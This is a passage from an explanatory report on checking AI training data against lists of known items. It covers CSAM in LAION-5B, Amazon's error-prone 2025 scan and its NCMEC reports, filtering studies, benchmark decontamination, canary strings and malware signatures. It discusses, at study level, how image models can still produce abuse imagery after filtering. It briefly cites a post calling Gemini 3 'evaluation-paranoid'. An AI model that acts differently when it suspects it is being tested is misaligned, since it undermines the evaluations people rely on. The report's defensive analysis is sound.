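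LAION also objected to how Stanford disclosed Thiel's findings. It learned of them from Bloomberg one day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first, so that it can fix the problem before the public hears of it.

### Possessing an image and being able to make one

Cleaning a dataset addresses the harm of possessing abuse images, so deleting a copy is worthwhile even if no model behaves differently as a result. A model's ability to produce new abuse images is a separate harm, and it can exist even if no one has kept a real one.

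American law covers abuse images much better than it covers models trained on them. *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) notes that the federal definition refers to visual depictions. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, probably fall outside that definition even if the developer trained it on real abuse images. Gupta wants lawmakers to close the gap. British law has begun to deal with tools as well as images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) offers police guidance on new offences covering software for creating or sharing fake intimate images.

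Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, and cleaning LAION-5B did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that when Re-LAION-5B came out, he praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the day before, which it called a planned retirement of old research models. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

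A model trained only on cleaned data might still be able to produce abuse images by combining concepts in the way Thiel described. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filtering in another web-scale dataset, reaches the same conclusion and considers removing all pictures of people instead. That would deal with both harms, but software that detects people makes too many mistakes to guarantee that every picture is removed, and a model trained without pictures of people would have few uses.

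### Filtering out pictures of children

A narrower option is to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommended this in 2024, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children would work.

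The study first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9 percent of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35 percent of those that did not. When applied to Conceptual Captions, which has 2.3 million pictures, this filter left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. In LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million, it left about 519,000. It removed roughly 27 percent of each dataset, mostly pictures without children.

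Next, the team trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Testing them on CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the team used a harmless combination of concepts, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the images. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The team calculated how many attempts would bring that chance to 95 percent.

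*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, up to about ten more than the unfiltered models. This means that more than a fifth of the filtered models' attempts succeeded. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be about 15 years old on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. Ten extra attempts might discourage a casual user, but an image takes seconds to generate.

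Filtering offered even less protection against people who could modify the model. Further training on ordinary pictures of children almost eliminated the difference in the number of attempts. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion that predated a particular Pokémon character. The model could not draw the character at first, but after further training on pictures of the character, it could draw it and even add glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when anyone can download it.

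The filter also had side effects. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in its training data had children in them. The filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother.

A child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than CSAM, so the number of attempts may not apply to CSAM. The models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, where the same detection rate misses more pictures. They tested the filter alone, but companies that run their own models can add other safeguards, such as checks on requests and generated pictures.

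### Filtering out unsafe pictures in general

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's output depends on the share of unsafe pictures in its training data. They used a classifier to label nearly 8 million pictures for nudity, violence, hate, self-harm and other categories, then trained versions of the same model on datasets with different proportions of unsafe pictures. Each version generated 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe results.

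| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first few percent of unsafe pictures made the most difference. For ordinary requests, about 1 percent of the results were unsafe whatever the training data contained.

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, the unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Doubling the length of training, so that each unsafe picture was used twice as many times, barely changed the result.

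No filter brought the unsafe share of the output close to zero. The team suspected that the first classifier had missed some unsafe pictures, so they trained another model only on pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe. That lowered the unsafe share from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. A model trained on filtered photographs from the web, instead of the AI-generated pictures in the main experiment, reached 23.1 percent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine individually harmless pictures into something unsafe. Replacing the component that processes the user's request with one trained to suppress unsafe content helped more than stricter filtering, lowering the share to 9.6 percent. Further training can undo some of the benefit. Training the cleanest model on a small set of attractive, safe pictures raised its unsafe share from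 16.6 to 25.3 percent.

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss of image quality, but Creţu and colleagues found that it distorted related concepts. The amount removed probably explains much of the difference. Friedrich's main filter removed 1.2 percent of the pictures, all of them flagged as unsafe, while Creţu's removed more than a quarter, including many harmless ones. Standard quality scores can also miss changes to a single concept, and Creţu's team found the distortions by testing specific words.

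Neither team trained a model on CSAM, and Friedrich and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about it. Still, the proportions suggest that deleting the 2,236 links LAION matched is unlikely to change what a model can do in general. Those links made up about 0.00004 percent of the dataset, while the smallest unsafe share above zero that Friedrich's team tested was 0.6 percent, about 16,000 times larger. LAION's content filter removed 1.1 percent of the dataset and is more likely to affect capability, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained on the dataset before and after filtering.

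List matching may do more to address Thiel's worry that a model trained on repeated copies of a picture would reproduce the actual victim. Deleting every copy would remove that risk for models trained afterwards, but LAION's exact hashes could find only copies that websites had not altered.

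## Amazon's scan of web data in 2025

Before training its own models, Amazon checked images and videos from the public web against lists of known harmful files. It set a loose threshold to miss as little as possible, at the risk of flagging more harmless files. LAION, by contrast, matched exact hashes, which miss altered copies but hardly ever flag a harmless picture. In 2025 Amazon reported every match to NCMEC. No other company has disclosed list matching on training data at this scale. The public learned about the scan in stages over almost a year and twice misread what Amazon had found.

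### Reports mistaken for AI-generated images

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The article's headline was that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper corrected the article a day later to say that the total also included attempts to create such images. NCMEC called the increase a "wake-up call", but neither it nor the newspaper explained what Amazon had found.

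The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means that someone believes the file is AI-generated. But companies also ticked it when a user asked a chatbot for abuse images, when a user uploaded a known image with a request, or when they found a known image in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had discussed this ambiguity with NCMEC in February 2025. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she recalls knowing that the figure did not necessarily mean 380,000 AI-generated images, but being unable to tell what it did mean.

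Companies also failed to mark many AI-generated files as such. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

### What Amazon had found

Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation of its reports in January 2026, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. An automatic tool had compared training data with a database of known abuse images, and about 99.97 percent of the reports came from data that Amazon did not own. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78 percent of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 did not involve AI-generated images.

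Pfefferkorn at first took this to mean that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of copies of known CSAM. But Amazon's spokesperson had also told Bloomberg that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" and got a high percentage of false positives, though the spokesperson did not give the figure. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

On April 8, 2026, Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon about its reports as part of an inquiry into eight technology companies. Amazon (2026) replied on April 22 that it had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025, and that people had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60 percent, were false positives, and Amazon had retracted those reports. Grassley released the companies' replies on June 1 (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, Amazon,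 TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate*, 2026).

Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, or 84 a day. The rate was about 2,100 a day in the first half of 2025, and the annual total implies about 3,900 a day in the second half, so reporting had not slowed after the first news stories.

### The totals without Amazon

NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, of which about 400,000 came from sources other than Amazon. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) used the smaller figure in November.

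NCMEC's later breakdown suggests that Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. The breakdown includes more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, nearly three times the number of all AI-related reports in 2024. In most of these reports, someone had used an AI tool on an existing abuse file.

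The breakdown also shows that Amazon looked so unusual next to its competitors in January mostly because of its false positives. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that other companies had together made only "a handful of reports" about training data. NCMEC now puts the number at more than 12,000, almost three times the number of items Amazon confirmed. Nobody has published how many of the 12,000 were correct, so it isn't clear whether Amazon or the other companies found more CSAM.

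### Why so many matches were wrong

Amazon's scan had a precision of 0.40 percent. For every true find there were about 250 false alarms.

Amazon has not named the hash algorithm or the database it used. The algorithm was almost certainly perceptual, because a cryptographic hash has no threshold to loosen. Loosening a perceptual hash's threshold adds matches to heavily edited copies of listed images, which can't outnumber the copies of listed images in the data. It also adds matches to harmless pictures that happen to resemble a listed image, and a web crawl contains billions of pictures that might.

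Steinebach's tests of PhotoDNA illustrate the trade-off between missed copies and false matches. Loosening the threshold to catch the last 1.3 percent of recompressed copies raised the false-match rate from zero to 0.6 percent of the original photographs. At the same rates, in a billion web images that included 5,000 copies of listed ones, the looser threshold would find 65 more copies and wrongly flag about six million pictures. Ordinary web pictures should produce fewer false matches, because Steinebach's photographs looked unusually alike. But his list had only 2,000 entries, and the clearinghouses' lists have millions, which creates more chances for a false match.

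A small number of images may account for many of Amazon's false positives. A web crawl can contain thousands of copies of the same nearly blank image, and if one copy falsely matches, they all do. Some matches counted as false positives may be correct ones that reviewers could not confirm, for example because they could not judge a person's age. Amazon has not published a breakdown that would settle either point.

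### What nobody can calculate

Amazon has not disclosed exactly how many items it scanned, giving the number only as "billions" in its account of its child-safety work in 2025. The false positive rate and the base rate depend on that number, but precision does not.

In the symbols of the precision formula, Amazon's letter supplies two numbers. The correct flags, prN, come to 4,376, and the wrong ones, (1 − p)fN, come to 1,093,671. Almost every item is harmless, so 1 − p is very close to 1. Dividing the second number by the first then gives:

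f ≈ 250pr

Recall, r, cannot be more than 1, so the false positive rate was at most about 250 times the base rate. To go further, one has to guess N:

| If Amazon scanned | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Items confirmed as CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion items | One in 1,800 | One in 457,000 |
| 10 billion items | One in 9,100 | One in 2.3 million |
| 50 billion items | One in 46,000 | One in 11 million |

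Even in the first row, the tool handled more than 99.9 percent of harmless items correctly. It still produced 250 false alarms for each true find because CSAM was so rare in the data.

The table also shows that the 4,376 confirmed items are a poor guide to how common CSAM is on the web. If Amazon scanned about eight billion items, its rate would match that of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, one in 1.8 million. The rate would be higher if Amazon scanned fewer items and lower if it scanned more.

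Recall would remain unknown even if Amazon published N, because nobody has counted the CSAM that the scan missed. This is a serious gap, since the whole argument for a loose threshold is that it catches more CSAM. Amazon could partly fill the gap by checking how many of the 4,376 confirmed items a stricter threshold would also have caught. If it would have caught nearly all of them, the loose threshold produced a million false alarms while finding very little additional CSAM.

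### Dropping a picture and reporting it

Amazon says it over-flagged on purpose to avoid accidentally training on abuse images. This makes sense as a way to clean a dataset. Even if the company scanned only two billion items, it lost less than 0.06 percent of them to false positives. LAION's content filter removed about 20 times that share.

Someone has to deal with each allegation that a file is illegal, but Amazon's reports gave NCMEC almost no information for doing so. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file, its hash or where Amazon had found it. NCMEC normally uses such details to get an image taken down or to direct a case to the right police force. It told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

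If Amazon had attached files or hashes, NCMEC could also have compared them with its own records and noticed that nearly all the matches were wrong. Unlike C3P's analysts in Thiel's audit, NCMEC's analysts had no images to look at. They were spared a million harmless ones, but they also couldn't pick out the 4,376 correct matches among the reports. Companies remove an image 2.6 days, on average, after NCMEC asks them to. For some of the correct matches, more than a year probably passed before NCMEC learned where the images were.

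Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's response to this criticism. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information for actionable reports because the data came from third parties. It said it had also set up a separate channel to keep these reports apart from its others. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative described the systems as "intentionally designed" not to collect or keep information about the content.

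This is hard to reconcile with later events. By April 2026, people had reviewed the flagged items, and Amazon had given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed CSAM where it could find them. At least some of the information had therefore either existed all along or been recoverable, but Amazon did not explain which in its letter.

#### Who was to blame

Pfefferkorn criticised Amazon for knowingly sending NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports that were useless at best and wrong at worst, when a few sentences at the outset would have explained them. Pfefferkorn also faulted NCMEC, which had known for at least a year that its form was ambiguous, for letting the public believe for six months that there was a flood of AI-generated images, and wondered whether NCMEC had ever pressed Amazon about a 25-fold increase in reports.

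NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system over several years, and that no form can make up for what a company leaves out. A separate box for training data would have kept people from thinking the reports were about AI-generated images, but not from taking the reported files for real CSAM, because only Amazon knew how loose its threshold was. Amazon could also have explained its reports in the form's free-text field.

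#### Reviewing matches before reporting them

A company can have both clean data and accurate reports if it removes everything that a loose threshold flags but reports only what a person has confirmed. Amazon already worked this way in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, which matches customers' uploads against a list using software from Thorn and has people verify each match. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. The web scan produced 98 percent of the suspected CSAM that Amazon and its subsidiaries reported that year, but only about 17 percent of what they confirmed.

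At ten seconds each, reviewing Amazon's 1.1 million matches would take one person about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, which is manageable for a company of Amazon's size. A second automatic check can first reduce the number of matches to review. Amazon's matches contained one true positive for every 250 false ones, a far higher base rate than in the original data. If a different algorithm kept all the true positives and wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the rest, about 1,100 false positives would remain beside the 4,376 real items, and precision would rise from 0.4 to 80 percent. In practice, the gain would be smaller if both algorithms tended to make the same mistakes.

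Amazon says it has added filters that substantially reduce false positives, but it has not published a new rate. By August 2026 it had also begun using human reviewers to confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Its reports now include the file, the file name and the address the file came from.

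### What US law requires

Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they gain "actual knowledge" of it (U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*). A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report and up to $1 million after that. Congress raised these maximums in 2024 from $150,000 and $300,000. Providers must also preserve the contents of a report for a year.

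The law does not require anyone to search for CSAM, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary. A developer that scans its training data takes on a legal duty for each image it confirms as CSAM. Without scanning, it never gains actual knowledge of such images and has nothing to report.

The law also does not specify what a report must contain. It lists useful details, such as a suspect's identity and location, the web address and the image itself, but a provider includes them at its "sole discretion". The list suits a platform that catches a customer uploading an image. Amazon left out the web address, which is usually the most useful detail a developer can supply, because an image from a web crawl has no customer attached.

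These rules encourage companies to over-report, since a company risks a large fine for withholding a report but no comparable penalty for filing a million wrong ones. Still, the law probably did not require Amazon to report matches before anyone had reviewed them, because a match from a tool that its owner expects to be wrong most of the time is hardly actual knowledge of a crime.

### Proposals to guide and protect developers

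The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* restricts lawsuits and criminal charges against providers over how they carry out their duties to report and preserve CSAM. It is less clear what protects a developer that searches a dataset for CSAM before it has any duty to report.

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill on CSAM in training data in July 2025, about two weeks after the first news about Amazon's reports. U.S. Congress' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting this material. It covers data scraped from the web, and applies to AI developers and to companies that collect such data for others.

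Anyone who followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over detecting, removing or reporting CSAM. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill would leave the existing duty to report unchanged and would not require anyone to scan.

The bill leaves open the questions that Amazon's case raised, such as whether a person must confirm a match before the company reports it and what the report must include. Unless NIST answers them in the framework, a developer could file a million unchecked reports and still claim to have followed the guidance. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the day the senators introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

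A broader bill, the STOP CSAM Act, has gone further. It targets material on platforms rather than in training data, and would change how platforms report to NCMEC, require annual transparency reports and let victims sue companies that host CSAM. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Dick Durbin moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026).

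Neither bill would settle whether developers may test finished models for the ability to produce CSAM. Such a test could itself create illegal images. Pfefferkorn argues in a Tech Policy Press article, *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that a narrow exemption from prosecution for this testing would be the most useful step the federal government could take. Arkansas has made an exception in state law, but that does not protect anyone from federal charges.

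### Voluntary commitments

Developers currently scan their training data voluntarily. Amazon did so under principles written by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which it committed to in April 2024. It used Thorn's software for Amazon Photos but not for the web scan.

Other developers told Bloomberg they scan too. Google and OpenAI have found possible CSAM in their training data and reported it. Meta would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. These answers are hard to compare without knowing how much each company scanned, which list it used and how close a match had to be. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said far more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets over the past year, including "some of the biggest players", but he would not name them.

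## Lists of known items in text and code

The reference lists in the cases so far held pictures. Developers also check training data against lists of text, most often the test questions in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for grading finished models. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well by memorizing them, so developers try to delete every copy from the data before training, a step they call decontamination.

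Searching training data for benchmark questions avoids most of the problems of searching it for abuse images. Anyone may possess a public benchmark, so developers can match against the text itself instead of hashes, and they don't need a clearinghouse. The list is also complete, because a benchmark contains only the questions its makers put in it. If list matching works on any kind of text, it should work on benchmarks.

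### Shared sequences of words

The usual program looks for runs of consecutive words that appear both in a training document and in a test question. Researchers call a run of *n* words an n-gram. Take this invented question, which has 20 words:

*A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?*

The question contains 13 runs of eight words, the first of which is "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls". The program stores these runs, usually as hashes, and compares them with every run of eight words in the training data. A page that quotes the question will match no matter what else is on it.

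The length of the run works like the threshold of a perceptual hash. Suppose a page has "sold" where the question has "sells". Five of the question's 13 eight-word runs don't include that word, so the page still matches. But all eight of its 13-word runs do, so a program that looks for 13-word runs would miss the page. Shorter runs survive more edits but also turn up by chance in unrelated text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues surveyed nine model releases in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) and found lengths from 10 to 20, with no consensus.

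Some chance matches are easy to prevent. *MixtureVitae* (2025) lower-cased all text, removed very common words and filtered out stock phrases such as exam instructions before making its 13-word runs. It also dropped any run that appeared in a benchmark's practice questions, which developers may use for training.

Multiple-choice tests cause more false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that share the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". The options alone are long enough to produce a match.

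*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a method that deals with this by scoring each match. The method splits a test item into question, answer and any accompanying passage. When it finds a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training document, it extends the match as far as the two texts agree. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short questions must match more closely than long ones.

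The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it published. When it compiled its figures, it had deleted 88,625 documents and had two datasets left to finish. About 85 percent of the matches came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and its successor MMLU-Pro. The highest share of matching documents in any dataset was 0.026 percent. Most of the matches were near-exact copies. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the method cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so this is poor evidence that looser copies are rare.

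### Why paraphrases escape

The baker question could also appear on a web page in this form:

*By midday a bakery has sold 70 of the rolls it baked, which filled a dozen trays of eight. How many remain?*

The two versions have the same calculation and the same answer, 26. But the longest run of words they share is "how many", and no useful program could treat that as a match.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on such paraphrases. They used a language model to reword the questions in three benchmarks, trained small models on the reworded questions, and then tested those models on the original benchmarks.

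| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training the same Llama model on MMLU questions in Chinese also raised its score on the English test, to 80.9.

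The team then checked whether detection methods could distinguish 100 pairs of original and reworded MMLU questions from 100 random pairs. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1; a score is high only when both precision and recall are high. Matching ten-word runs scored 0 on every set of paraphrases and translations. Comparing embeddings did better. With one embedding model, it scored at least 0.8 on English paraphrases but below 0.2 on Chinese translations. The best method used embeddings to find the training items closest to each question, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was the same question in other words. It scored at least 0.94 on every set.

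Both ends of that range make the contrast look larger than it would be in practice. The rewording procedure was designed to retry whenever a detector such as word matching still recognised the result, so a score of 0 shows that paraphrases can escape detection, but not how often ordinary ones do. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost none would be in a real training set, so the two-step method would be less precise there.

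#### Paraphrases in real training data

Yang and colleagues also ran their method on real datasets. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a large collection of source code, they found rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Most of these could have been written without reference to the test. One HumanEval problem, for example, asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, a standard exercise that thousands of people have written independently. A match in text or code is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a match between abuse images, where the matching file is almost always a copy of the listed one.

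Spiesberger and colleagues did a larger search of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish everything they train on. They used embeddings to find the training items closest to each test problem and asked a language model whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 percent of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

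The CodeForces figure is less reliable than the MBPP one. The judging model accepted up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs as duplicates when checked against human labels. With 100 candidates for each problem in each of five datasets, even a much smaller error rate would produce a false duplicate for many problems. The team had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which must have removed some of these errors. The first judge also missed many real duplicates, and the team regards its figures as lower bounds.

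Standard decontamination would have removed very few of these duplicates. The best single method, GPT-4's search for shared 50-character strings, caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9 and 0.6 percent, respectively.

This is partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs, the problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm that solves them, so word matching was unlikely to find them. Another 25 percent were near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language. The methods missed more than half of these, even if every pair they caught was in this group.

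Exact matching can also fail if nobody runs it properly. One of Olmo 3's datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported results. The team has since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on ordinary data to which they had added reworded murder-mystery puzzles from a benchmark called MuSR. They included four rewordings of each puzzle among 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from the MBPP duplicates. On puzzles with no rewording in the training set, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data. In separate tests, training on text that was merely close to the MuSR questions in embedding space barely changed the score. Training on the rewordings therefore improved the models' scores on other puzzles of the same kind, and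 deleting only exact copies would not have prevented this.

### What developers do now

Most developers still look for matching words. Of the nine releases in Spiesberger's survey, only Gemini 2.5's documentation mentions checking for similar meaning, and it does not explain how. Claude Opus 4.5's developers looked for exact matches and shared 20-word runs, among other checks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller project, a cybersecurity model whose developers first looked for exact copies and shared eight-word runs, then also searched embeddings for paraphrases.

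The gap matters more as developers train on text that other models have rewritten. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes an audit of web pages that language models had rephrased as tutorials and in other formats. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents shared a ten-word run with a test question, and the study concludes that contamination is negligible. But rephrasing a page that contains a test question tends to break up the ten-word runs that the audit looked for.

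One remedy is to match documents before rewriting them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated English web text into 36 languages for training. Before translating, it removed English documents that matched test questions, because comparing words can miss a translated question. This works only for changes the developer makes, so it doesn't catch paraphrases that were already on the web.

Developers also look for signs of contamination in the finished model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition but warned that contamination might have inflated the result, and called decontamination "not an exact science". According to the summary *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic tested the later Claude Mythos Preview by having a model compare answers on a programming test with the official solutions and estimate the likelihood that each answer was memorized.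 For test questions that contain pictures, Anthropic filtered the training data with perceptual hashes.

### MinHash, a perceptual hash for documents

Matching short runs of words can find a quotation in a long page. Dataset builders use MinHash, the closest text equivalent of a perceptual hash, to find whole documents that are nearly the same, such as two copies of a news article with different headers.

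MinHash begins with the set of word runs in each document, often runs of about five words. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing the full sets would take too long for billions of documents, so the program reduces each set to a short code:

1. Use a hash function to give every run a random-looking number.
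2. Keep only the smallest number in each document.
3. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 128 in all, to get a code of 128 numbers.

At each position in the code, every run that appears in either document has the same chance of getting the smallest number. The two documents' codes agree at that position exactly when the run with the smallest number is in both documents, so the probability of agreement is J. The share of the 128 positions that agree is therefore an estimate of J, with a standard error of about 0.035 when the true similarity is 0.8.

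An article of 1,000 words has 996 runs of five words if none repeats. Swapping its two halves breaks only the four runs that cross the middle, so the similarity stays above 0.99. Cutting the last 200 words lowers it to 0.80. Changing single words lowers it more per word, because each word belongs to five runs. Twenty scattered changes reduce the similarity to 0.82, and changing every tenth word reduces it to 0.33. At a cut-off of 0.8, a common choice, MinHash can still match an article after trimming, reordering or light editing, but not after a thorough rewrite.

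MinHash is also unsuited to finding a test question inside a longer page. The baker question has 16 runs of five words, so its similarity to a 1,000-word page that quotes it in full is only 0.016. None of the nine releases in Spiesberger's survey reports using MinHash for decontamination. When Spiesberger's team tried it in combination with 13-word runs, it caught 0.09 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and none from MBPP.

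Perceptual hashes have a similar limit, but new versions of a text are much easier to make than new photographs of a scene, because anyone who has read a paragraph can reword it without having to be anywhere in particular.

### Canary strings

Some authors try to make matching easier by adding a canary string, a long, unique code, to their documents. Developers can search for the code and leave those documents out of training. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, popularised the idea in 2022. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, other benchmarks later included the BIG-bench code so that developers who searched only for that code would exclude them too.

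This is technically the easiest kind of list matching, because the list has only a handful of entries, an exact search is enough, and a long random code almost never appears by accident. The search still works if the questions are paraphrased, as long as the code stays on the page.

But this works only if authors add the code, anyone who copies the material keeps it, and developers filter for it. The evidence suggests that the last step often fails. The LessWrong post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench code, which they could hardly do unless they had seen it in training.

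In Google's case this was a choice. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed the company searches for the contents of tests instead of the code. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini, called this the stronger method because it catches test questions even on pages without the code. The post disagrees, arguing that Google's method leaves in related material that developers would also want to exclude and cannot easily find any other way. The two methods miss different things, and the commenter would have preferred to use both.

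A model that can recite the code has not necessarily seen the test, because people also put the code in blog posts about testing AI. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from Gemini's ability to recite the code that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but Gemini could have learned it from those posts.

Researchers might add canary strings to sensitive papers, but the strings are of little use against hazards such as terrorist propaganda, whose authors want readers and have no reason to add them.

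### Malware signatures in code

Developers can use lists from the antivirus industry to find malicious code. The team that built The Stack v2, the dataset used to train the code-writing model StarCoder2, scanned its source code, notebooks and programmers' discussions with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. They added unofficial signatures from a group called SaneSecurity, except those SaneSecurity considered prone to false alarms. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000.

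A signature can be stricter or looser than a hash. *Automatically Mining Program Build Information via Signature Matching* (2013) describes the types that ClamAV accepts. The simplest is an MD5 hash of the whole file. The next is a fixed string of bytes, which matches any file that contains it. More flexible signatures allow gaps between strings or combine several patterns with logical rules, and the most powerful are small programs that can run any test their author writes. An analyst can therefore describe the part of a virus that its variants share, which is impossible with a perceptual hash.

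Like any list, signatures detect only what is already known. *Google Android* (2009), a review of phone security, notes that signatures produce few false alarms but need constant updating.

Antivirus signatures can miss malicious source code. Antivirus companies write signatures for the files that infect computers, and many of those are compiled programs, which share few bytes with their source code. A script that runs as plain text may match, but changing its variable names could be enough to hide it from a simple signature. The 59,442 files are the ones that resembled known malware, and the number of malicious files that remained is unknown.

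Removing infected files keeps them away from people who download the dataset, but a model can still learn how attacks work from security textbooks and from code that no scanner would flag.

### Terrorist publications

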